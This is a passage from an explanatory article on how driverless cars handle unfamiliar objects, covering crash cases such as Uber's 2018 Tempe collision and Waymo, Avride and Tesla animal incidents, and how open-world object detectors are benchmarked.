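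Geometry alone also leaves out information that affects how the car should respond. A large plastic bag and a concrete block can fill the same space, but only the block justifies an emergency stop. A deer on the verge takes up no space in the lane, so a car that checks only for free road would pass it at full speed. To slow the car in time, the planner needs some sign that the object might move, which even a rough category such as "animal" could provide.

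Waymo's separate safety layer checks each proposed path and can catch a bad plan, but it can prevent a collision with an unfamiliar object only if it has data showing the object is there. If that data comes only from the detector that missed the object, the system can fail silently, which is a danger *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns about.

### Will more data cover the rare cases?

Data has made driverless cars safer. In December 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. A fleet can evidently do well without a complete list of objects, and more driving will add examples of many missing objects.

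How much this helps depends on how the rare cases are spread. Suppose that a car meets some dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles, and that engineers permanently fix each kind after its first appearance. If there are only ten kinds, each appears about once every 100,000 miles, and the engineers will have found all of them long before the fleet has driven 200 million miles. If there are 100,000 kinds, each appears about once in a billion miles. After 200 million miles, the chance that a given kind has turned up is

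1 − e^(−0.2) = 18%

The fleet would still meet a new surprise about every 12,200 miles. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true distribution, but they show why driving many miles does not by itself prove that the list is nearly complete.

Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that models trained on petabytes of driving data still had trouble with rare road scenes. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Waymo wrote in August 2026 that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road", and it uses simulation to create rare events before its cars meet them. Simulation can produce many versions of an event, but someone or something still has to generate the missing object. Koopman expects AI-generated training data to help but not to be enough.

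Retraining may also fail after developers have found the gap. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training contributes to the problem, because it can be hard to work out which data will change an unwanted behaviour, but says the cause is not yet clear.

Even so, the remaining risk may be acceptable. Koopman says that developers need to catch enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk, and that catching all of them was never the goal. In a small operating domain with few kinds of object, more data might be enough. On open roads, the objection is a good reason to keep labelling, but it doesn't settle what the car should do when it first encounters a new kind of object.

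### Is it dangerous to brake for every oddity?

A car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause the car behind to hit it. Schmarje and colleagues consider a false detection that triggers emergency braking potentially as dangerous as a missed object. False alarms also affect human supervisors. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because most alarms turn out to be false.

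The objection is a good argument against braking fully for every flag, but the safety argument requires only that the planner receive the flag. The planner can then slow gently, leave more room, change lanes or briefly collect more sensor data. It can reserve full braking for an object that is solid, close and in the vehicle's path. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call for methods that separate harmless anomalies from potentially hazardous ones.

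A second source of information can remove some false alarms. Schmarje and colleagues' system checks how distance changes within each box. Distance changes steadily across a flat road marking but stays nearly constant across the face of an upright object. On average, this check reduced the false positive rate by 18.4% and raised recall, the share of unknown objects found, by 4.1%. This helps but is far from a complete solution. Flags provide little protection if so many are false that the planner has to ignore them, so the safety argument depends on a tolerable false alarm rate.

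### Do models without a class list avoid the problem?

An end-to-end model does not have to label objects. If it produces no labels, it cannot mislabel a deer as a car, so the second premise does not apply to it in its original form. Several developers now prefer this design, partly because they think it handles unusual situations better.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, explained in late 2025 why the company chose end-to-end AI over separate modules. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he said that separate modules were "so much easier to debug", but that Tesla found it very difficult to write human values into code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that a network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving. This is a serious advantage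 when a car meets an unfamiliar object, because whether to cross a lane line to avoid it depends on its size, the oncoming traffic and much else, and programmers can't write a rule for every combination.

Vijay Badrinarayanan, vice president of AI at the British company Wayve, makes a similar case. He said in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict. Human drivers stay safe, he said, because they behave more conservatively when they do not know what will happen next. To do the same, a system must somehow register that it is in such a situation, which is close to the conclusion of the safety argument. Wayve's model also produces a map of safe paths as an intermediate output, which engineers could examine for signs of caution.

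Waymo also uses end-to-end AI, but told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that such models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot "hit refresh" after a mistake. All these companies are defending their own products. Nissan, a Wayve customer, calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but finds it hard to see how the system makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, would not call either approach safer.

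A model without a class list can still fail on things missing from its training data. The argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* still applies, because it requires only that the system detect when its inputs differ from the training data in ways that make it perform badly. For an end-to-end model, the flag could be a separate anomaly score or an internal signal that makes the model drive more cautiously.

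A study of language models gives indirect evidence that a system free to report anything may still omit something critical. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, critical finding. When the instructions asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the second one in nearly every case. When the instructions asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the models mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of cases. The same effect appeared, more weakly, in 36 driving scenarios.

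These models answered in text and did not steer a car, so their percentages can't be applied to Tesla or Wayve. But the models were not given a list of object classes, and they could report the second finding when the task allowed it. In another test of 24 scenarios, a separate model with open-ended instructions to look for omissions restored every missing finding. This supports using a second check that does not share the main system's narrow task.

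### What a flag leaves undone

Flagging an unfamiliar object does not by itself make the vehicle's response safe. Robotaxis can ask remote staff for help, but a reliable flag meets only the first of Koopman's four conditions for this to work: the car must recognise that it needs help, the remote assistant must understand the scene, the assistant must have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the company must limit the harm from the assistant's own mistakes.

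When an animal is in the road, the main problem with remote help is delay. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. At 25 metres per second, a car covers 250 metres in ten seconds, so it has to respond to a deer without waiting for a person. Remote help is better suited to a car that has already stopped in front of something strange. Even then, a power cut or an earthquake could leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, and Koopman urges companies to plan for enough staff to handle such a surge.

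The argument also covers only unfamiliar objects, but some dangerous scenes contain only familiar ones. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. If he had driven between them, the car would have caught the leash and dragged the dog. A detector trained on people and dogs could have classified both correctly without flagging anything.

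## What collisions with animals and other hazards show

If the safety argument is right, some collisions should involve objects that the driving system could not identify. The public record contains few clear cases, and companies rarely publish what their software perceived before a crash. In the best-documented case, the system applied its label for unknown objects several times, but the car still killed a pedestrian.

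### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

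Uber's system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant an unknown object. It then predicted a path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
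|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

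The first detection came early enough for the car to stop. The car was then travelling at 44 mph, roughly 110 metres from the point of impact. With half a second's delay and braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 38 metres.

The system failed to predict that Herzberg would cross. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted her path from the goal it assigned to that class. For example, it expected a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The label "pedestrian" might have led to a better prediction, but the system never applied it to Herzberg. The NTSB found that the design did not account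 for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of an object it treated as stationary. It abandoned the plan 0.3 seconds later, when it predicted that the "bicycle" would be in its lane. Avoiding the collision now required harder braking than Uber allowed, and the software held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added to limit reactions to false alarms. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit Herzberg.

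The car still had about 22 metres to travel before the impact, and immediate hard braking, at 7 m/s², would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. Uber changed this after the crash.

The system reported an unknown object, but the planner used that report poorly. Software can calculate an object's velocity from two positions and the time between them, without knowing what the object is. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 metres in two seconds, which is most of a lane's width. If the tracker had kept Herzberg's earlier positions when its label for her changed, it could have predicted that she would enter the car's path.

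Uber later made the system keep these positions. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this estimate itself, after its engineers had studied the crash.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. Even so, the result supports keeping a second check that does not depend on the main software's labels.

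The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The software had classes for both people and bicycles, so the crash involved a familiar kind of object in a situation the designers had not provided for.

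### Kangaroos and the distance to a jumping animal

The best-known animal example also involves Volvo, but it comes from the company's tests rather than a collision. Volvo had developed a system to detect large animals such as deer, elk and caribou. In 2017 David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that the system misjudged how far away kangaroos were. It used the ground as a reference for distance, so a kangaroo seemed further away in mid-hop and closer when it landed.

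Simple geometry explains the error. A camera can estimate an animal's distance from the place where its feet appear to touch the road. If the feet are off the ground, the line of sight through them meets the road further away. For a camera at height h, and an animal at distance d with its feet at height u,

apparent distance = d × h / (h − u)

Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and the kangaroo is 30 metres away. At the top of a hop half a metre high, the kangaroo appears to be 30 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 47 metres away. It lands about a third of a second later and appears to be 30 metres away again. A tracker using these figures would calculate that the kangaroo had approached at about 50 metres per second, or 180 km/h.

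Kangaroos were probably missing from the system's original training data, which would make them unknown unknowns. But Pickett described an error in judging distance, and labelling the kangaroos "unknown" would not have corrected it. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so they avoid this mistake.

### The cat under a stopped Waymo

On 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo in San Francisco killed Kit Kat, a cat that lived in a neighbourhood shop. Waymo at first said the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Security video contradicted this, showing that the cat had been under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds (Mission Local, 2025). Witnesses recalled that it had sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before that.

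A woman crouched by the car and tried to coax the cat out. When she stepped back, the car drove off. Waymo confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath, according to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025). A Waymo spokeswoman's description of the car's footage matched the security video. Waymo has not said publicly whether the detector found the cat while it sat in front of the car, or how it labelled the cat.

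Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, attributed the death to a lack of "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She told Mission Local that autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory". That claim is too broad, since even Uber's 2018 system kept a record of an object's past positions as long as its classification of the object did not change. But the car drove off with a cat beneath it, so its software either never detected the cat or did not use that information.

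An "unknown" label could have helped here if the software had kept it. A rule that the car must not move if something has gone underneath and not come out would work equally well for a cat, a ball or a child. The car would have to detect the object before it disappeared from view, but would not have to identify it.

The woman's behaviour was another clue, but Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told the Times that the car probably could not work out that someone crouching and looking underneath it might mean there was a problem. The car waited until she had moved out of its path. Because pedestrians are a known class, a detector for unfamiliar objects would not be expected to flag her.

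### Two dogs

About a month later, another Waymo hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco, and the company confirmed that the dog had died. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) reproduces a Waymo crash report that matches the collision. According to the crash report, the car was traveling at 20 mph in clear weather at 8:17 p.m. when its front right side hit an animal in its lane. The crash report does not give a cause.

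According to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, a passenger wrote on Reddit that the dog had been "rolling around in the street". If so, the car may have had time to stop, since a car travelling at 20 mph stops in about 10 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay. But the passenger's account does not show when the dog first came into the sensors' view. The detector could have missed the dog, or the planner could have failed to respond to a correct detection.

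Waymo's system probably had a class for dogs. Another of its cars had killed a dog in San Francisco in May 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). Waymo said then that the system had "correctly identified the dog", which ran out from behind a parked vehicle, but could not avoid it (quoted in InsideEVs, *‘Folks on the Sidewalk Started Yelling’*). If Waymo's account is accurate, the parked vehicle hid the dog until it was too late, and neither a better label nor an "unknown" flag would have prevented the collision.

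### The duck in Austin

On 31 March 2026, a self-driving car operated by Avride killed a nesting duck near a park in Austin, Texas. Its autonomous system was driving, with a human safety operator behind the wheel. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a resident who wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all".

Avride called the event a "wildlife collision" and paused testing nearby, according to Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (2026). The company later replayed the scene in simulation, considered improvements to its technology and removed some streets around the lake from its operating area, according to The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over and killed*. Avride has not published a cause.

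If the resident was right that the car did not slow, there are at least three possible explanations. The detector may have treated the duck as background. It may have reported an object that the planner classed as harmless. Or the detection may have been correct, but the planner rated braking for a small bird as not worth the risk. An "unknown" label would help in the first case and perhaps the second, but not the third. The human operator apparently did not stop the car either, which could mean that the duck was hard to see or that the operator was not paying attention.

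Other official documents about Avride do not settle the question. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into the company's system in May 2026. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26003* covers 16 crashes and concerns behaviour such as changing lanes and responding to other vehicles. Avride then recalled its software because it could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). This is an official example of a driving system that was confident and wrong, but the fault concerns sideways movement, and the resident described a car that drove straight on.

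### Grey kittens at night

In October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m., an hour later than before. He said Tesla's main remaining task at night was to avoid pets that are hard to see: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Tesla has not linked this weakness to a particular collision. Potter notes in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that the cars' cameras need enough light and contrast to separate an animal from the road.

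A kitten can be almost invisible in a dark image even if kittens are a known class with thousands of labelled examples. If its pixels barely differ from those of the road, a detector for unfamiliar objects will struggle as much as a detector for cats. Lidar depends much less on street lighting because it supplies its own light. Musk maintains that cameras "can see very well in the dark" with the right processing, but Tesla still ends its Austin service at 11 p.m., which removes the difficult late-night hours from its operational design domain.

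### How often human drivers hit animals

Human drivers also kill many animals. San Francisco does not keep a count, but a spokeswoman for the city's animal control agency estimated that cars kill hundreds a year, according to a New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. At the time, the agency's cooler held the bodies of 12 cats that cars had probably hit in the previous few weeks.

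The Federal Highway Administration estimated in a 2008 report to Congress that vehicles in the United States collide with large animals one to two million times a year. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so this is roughly one collision for every 1.5 to 3 million miles. The estimate is old and leaves out cats, small dogs and ducks.

The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* counts at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo cars between mid-2021 and late 2025, five of them fatal to the animal. Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by the end of that period, which suggests about one collision every seven million miles. This doesn't show that its cars are several times better than human drivers at avoiding animals. The national figure for animal collisions comes largely from deer and other big animals, which are rare on the city streets where Waymo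 mostly drives. Waymo also has to report crashes that a human driver may never mention, such as hitting a cat.

### Familiar objects in closed lanes

Waymo's most serious trouble in 2026 involved traffic cones, signs and police officers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. In six events in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under active construction. Waymo said the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

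Waymo changed the software in June and resumed freeway driving on the 25th. The cars would now slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and remote staff could do more to help. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

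On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that before its cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company responded that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

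The department also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a "traffic break". Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that police do this by putting on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Even if a detector labelled every police car correctly, the planner could still treat them as slow vehicles to overtake. The meaning of cones also depends on how they are arranged, since a row across a lane closes it but a single cone on the verge means little.

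A detector that flags only unfamiliar objects would probably not have raised an alert in these scenes. A warning that the whole scene was unusual might have made the cars slow down and request help. Waymo's June update worked partly in this way by making cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, but the problem returned.

Two other Waymo recalls concern cars that detect a hazard but, as in Tempe, do not respond to it safely. On faster roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

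### Assigning the causes

None of these cases clearly involves a known unknown, but such collisions may still happen. An outsider would need the company's images and its list of labels to identify one, and companies do not normally publish either. The record also contains little evidence about rare animals, because robotaxis have driven mostly in cities, where the animals they meet are usually pets.

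The table gives the most likely cause of each case, and "not established" where nobody has published enough to choose one.

| Case | Cause | Would an "unknown" answer have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian with a bicycle, 2018 | Unfamiliar situation | The system gave one repeatedly; it needed to track the object's movement as well |
| Volvo, kangaroos in tests, 2017 | Class probably absent from training | Not with the distance error |
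| Waymo, dog, May 2023 | Object out of view until too late, by Waymo's account | No |
| Waymo, Kit Kat, October 2025 | Object out of view under the car | Yes, if the software had detected the cat earlier and remembered it |
| Waymo, dog, November 2025 | Not established | Unclear |
| Avride, duck, March 2026 | Not established | Only if the detector missed or misjudged the duck |
| Tesla, grey kittens at night, 2026 | Known class hard to see | Probably not, with so little contrast |
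| Waymo, construction zones and closed lanes, 2026 | Unfamiliar situation | Not for single objects; a warning about the whole scene might have |
| Waymo, police traffic break and hand signals, 2026 | Unfamiliar situation | Same |
| Waymo, flooded lanes, 2026 | Not established; the car detected the hazard but did not stop | No |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Not established; the car stopped but moved off too early | No |

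## Building a test that keeps the two kinds of unknown apart

Collision reports cannot show how well detectors handle each kind of unknown, but a laboratory test can, because the testers choose the images and the labels. They usually hide some of a dataset's labels from the detector. The hidden classes become known unknowns if their images stay in the training set, and unknown unknowns if the testers remove those images.

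### Holding a class out of the training images

In 2021 Miller and colleagues published a procedure for turning any labelled dataset into a test of unknown unknowns. With a small extension it covers known unknowns too:

1. Choose the known classes, such as cars, pedestrians, cyclists and dogs.
2. Choose the classes to hold out and divide them into two groups, for example deer as known unknowns and kangaroos as unknown unknowns.
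3. Delete the deer labels but keep the images. Remove every training and validation image that contains a kangaroo.
4. Search the remaining images for kangaroos that nobody labelled, and count the examples left for each known class.
5. Test the detector on images of all the classes, with the hidden labels restored, and report the results for deer and kangaroos separately.

Removing images can also remove known objects. Miller and colleagues give the example that holding out people while keeping handbags as a known class would discard many pictures of handbags. They recommend that the share of examples each known class keeps be at least equal to the share of classes that are known. In their version of COCO, 50 of the 80 classes are known, so each should keep at least 62.5% of its examples. They acknowledge that this is not always possible when many classes are related.

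Removing kangaroo pictures from the training data can also remove the scenery in them. Most kangaroo pictures show country roads in Australia, often at dusk. If they are all removed, the detector may not be trained on such roads either, and a later failure could come from the unfamiliar animal or the unfamiliar road. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping pictures of the same roads without kangaroos.

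Step 4 matters because the removal relies on labels, which are incomplete. Suppose 26,000 images remain and people check 3,000 of them at random without finding a kangaroo. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one image in 1,000 contains one, but that means about 26 images could still contain one. It is more effective to have a separate program rank all the images by how likely they are to show a kangaroo, and to check the top of the list by hand.

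A 20-second driving recording yields hundreds of nearly identical frames of the same animal, so developers should also assign each drive entirely to either training or testing. Otherwise the same deer can appear in both sets, and 200 test images may show a single encounter.

### Why the standard splits test mostly known unknowns

Most open-world detectors are compared on two ways of dividing COCO's 80 classes into four tasks. In each task the detector learns some new classes, and the classes of later tasks serve as the unknowns. The mixed split, which papers call M-OWODB or the OWOD split, spreads related classes across tasks. Its Task 1 covers the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, including six animals, while elephants, bears, zebras and giraffes stay unknown until Task 2. The grouped split, called S-OWODB or the OW-DETR split, keeps related classes together. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World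 Object Detection* (2025) notes that this puts all the animals in Task 1. *YOLO-UniOW* (2024) also uses a third benchmark, built from nuScenes to represent driving.

In both COCO divisions, a task's training set consists of the images that contain at least one of its classes, with labels for those classes only. For example, a photograph of a man at a dinner table is in the Task 1 training set because of the man, but the cup, fork and spoon in front of him are unlabelled. Objects of these kinds are later counted as unknown in the test.

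Lee and colleagues built a stricter test alongside their OW-Rep detector. They started from the grouped split and removed every training image that contained an object from a still-unknown class.

| | Images in the grouped split | Images after removal | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 89,490 | 26,296 | 71% |
| Task 2 | 55,870 | 23,509 | 58% |
| Task 3 | 39,402 | 28,558 | 28% |

71% of the Task 1 images contained at least one object that the detector was later supposed to recognise as unfamiliar. The mixed split has the same problem, since its Task 1 uses the VOC photographs in which Ammar and colleagues found so many unlabelled COCO objects. A few classes may be missing from the VOC images, but the published scores do not separate those classes from the rest.

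### Results on a stricter split

Lee and colleagues call their test the Unknown-Unknown split. They compared OW-Rep with several other detectors, including PROB, which scores how likely each region is to contain an object of any class. The table gives unknown recall, the share of unknown test objects that a detector finds and labels "unknown". The middle row comes from PROB's original publication, as reported in *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

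| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROB, mixed split | 18.84% | 16.04% | 17.28% |
| OW-Rep, mixed split | 30.56% | 26.74% | 28.21% |
| PROB, grouped split | 17.6% | 22.3% | 24.8% |
| PROB, Unknown-Unknown split | 21.04% | 29.85% | 33.37% |
| OW-Rep, Unknown-Unknown split | 37.27% | 45.93% | 45.81% |

Unknown recall rose for every method in every task on the stricter split. Taken at face value, this would mean that objects absent from training are easier to find than unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues write that existing methods do worse on this split, but that is true of only some scores for how well the detectors group similar objects.

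The two splits test the detector on different kinds of unknown object. In Task 1 of the mixed split, the unknown objects include four kinds of animal, and the detector has already learned six others. PROB found 87.8% of these unknown animals, against 18.84% of unknown objects overall. It also found 61% of the unknown trucks, which are the only unknown vehicles in that task. Resemblance to a known class evidently makes a large difference. The Unknown-Unknown split has no unknown animals, because every COCO animal is a known class from the start. Its unknown objects include furniture, food and sports equipment, so this split cannot show whether a detector trained on dogs and horses would flag a kangaroo.

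Comparing PROB on the grouped and Unknown-Unknown splits is fairer, because both group the classes the same way. Recall is higher after the removal in all three tasks, by 3 to 9 percentage points. This fits Miller and colleagues' view that training on unlabelled objects makes a detector ignore them. But different researchers trained the two detectors, and one had less than a third as many images as the other in Task 1, so the comparison is only suggestive.

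### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To measure the effect of unlabelled examples, a researcher would have to vary only whether the training images contain them. One way is to hold out two animals and swap them.

One possible test starts with 20,000 road images that contain neither deer nor kangaroos. Detector A trains on these plus 1,000 images with unlabelled deer, and detector B trains on the same 20,000 plus 1,000 images with unlabelled kangaroos. The two extra sets should match in scenery, lighting and number of known objects. Both detectors then run on the same test images, which include both animals. Deer are known unknowns for A and unknown unknowns for B, and the reverse is true of kangaroos.

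The effect of unlabelled examples on unknown recall is then

effect = ½ × [(deer recall of A − deer recall of B) + (kangaroo recall of B − kangaroo recall of A)]

Each bracket compares the two detectors on the same animal, so it does not matter if kangaroos are easier to spot than deer. If one detector is better overall, its advantage raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels out. Suppose A finds 20% of the deer and B finds 35%, while B finds 25% of the kangaroos and A finds 30%. The effect is ½ × (−15 − 5), or −10 percentage points, meaning that unlabelled examples made the animals harder to find.

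The researcher should repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same method rarely give identical detectors, and should try other pairs of animals. Repeating the training with 10, 100 and 1,000 unlabelled images would also show how many examples it takes before a class behaves like a known unknown. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ammar and colleagues ran such a comparison.

### Unseen animals in the pretraining data

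Even perfect removal covers only the images used in the final stage of training. According to Zhang and colleagues, most open-world detectors start from a base network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's standard list of 1,000 classes includes the wallaby, a small relative of the kangaroo. A detector whose road images contain no kangaroos can therefore still start with features shaped partly by pictures of a very similar animal.

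Helper models can also bring outside knowledge about objects into training. OW-Rep trains with more accurate boxes from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects of any class, and with information about which objects look alike from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. Both learned from image collections that Lee and colleagues did not filter. SAM accounts for almost all of the gain in unknown recall. Adding its boxes alone raised PROB's unknown recall from 21.04% to 36.71% in Task 1 of the stricter split. SAM could not outline the held-out classes in that split because the training images did not contain them, but its boxes could still improve how well the detector learned where objects in general begin and end.

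A helper can do more on the ordinary splits, because the training images contain the held-out objects. *USD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined SAM's outlines with a second change to the training method. In Task 1, it improved on the best earlier unknown recall by 14.3 points on the mixed split and 27.1 points on the grouped one. These gains are useful to anyone who wants a working detector, but they are weaker evidence of how a detector would respond to a truly new object.

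In *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zohar, Lozano and colleagues (2023) took a detector pretrained on large collections of images and text and used it to find anything matching the word "object". It found 69% of the unknown objects in Task 1 of the mixed split, against 19.4% for PROB. The figure rose to 79% when a language model suggested names for possible unknown objects. The researchers point out that these results are not directly comparable with those of earlier methods, because pretraining had inevitably exposed their detector to such everyday objects.

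They then tried the same approach on underwater photographs, aerial images, a video game, hand X-rays and brain surgery. The plain "object" prompt averaged 4.1% on unknown objects, and supplying the correct names raised this to only 10.6%. This second test used average precision, a stricter measure than recall, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the detector did poorly even with the correct names, so these images clearly fell outside what its pretraining covered.

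Pretraining also does not guarantee that a detector will recognise when an object is outside its list. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested seven such detectors on COCO, and all seven gave known names to unknown objects. One of them, ViLD, made this error 11.7 times as often as it confused one known class with another.

The cleanest remedy is to pretrain the base network on images without the held-out classes, which is expensive but possible with a labelled collection such as ImageNet. Nobody can check billions of web images for those classes in the same way. Developers who use a model pretrained on web images can at least report three groups of objects instead of two: those present but unlabelled in the road images, those absent from the road images but probably present in pretraining, and those absent from both as far as anyone can tell.

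Tuning causes a smaller leak of information about the unknown objects. Ammar and colleagues note that ORE, the first open-world detector, needs labelled unknown objects to set its decision rule. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by temporarily hiding 5 of their 20 known classes and tuning on those. With the best setting, their detector found over 70% of the objects in the hidden classes, but only 43.5% of the unknown objects in the real test. Objects from hidden classes can therefore be much easier to detect than the unknown objects they stand in for.

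### What the measures count

Suppose a test contains 200 unknown animals. The detector labels 60 of them "unknown", gives 90 the name of a known class, and misses 50. A developer can learn most of what they need from these three counts, but papers usually report one or more of the following measures instead.

Unknown recall is 60 / 200, or 30%. It counts the 90 misnamed animals and the 50 missed ones as equal failures, though a car may brake for an animal it misnames and drive into one it misses. It also ignores false alarms. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a program that covered the whole image in a dense grid of boxes marked "unknown" would find almost every unknown object. Most methods limit themselves to 100 boxes per image for this reason, but they can differ in how many of those boxes they mark "unknown". In one test, Zhang and colleagues' detector reached 42.5% unknown recall, against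 14.4% for another detector. When they allowed it only as many "unknown" boxes as the other detector used, about 12 per image, its recall fell to 20.7%, which was still higher but by a much smaller margin.

The limit of 100 boxes can exclude objects that a detector has found. In an early version of the same detector, unknown recall was 0.52%, although the network had correctly boxed and labelled another 61% of the unknown objects. Those boxes fell outside the top 100 because patches of background had higher scores. Reversing the order of the scores, with no further training, raised recall to 37.6%.

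Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects that a detector gives a known name, here 90. Later papers trace it to 2017 work by Miller and colleagues. Because it is a count, it grows with the size of the test. It also falls when a detector misses more objects, so a detector that reports nothing gets a perfect score of zero. Published figures can exceed the number of objects because the software evidently counts every wrong box, and a detector can draw several boxes around one animal.

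Wilderness impact measures how much unknown objects reduce the precision of the known classes, where precision is the share of detections that are correct:

wilderness impact = (precision without unknown objects / precision with them) − 1

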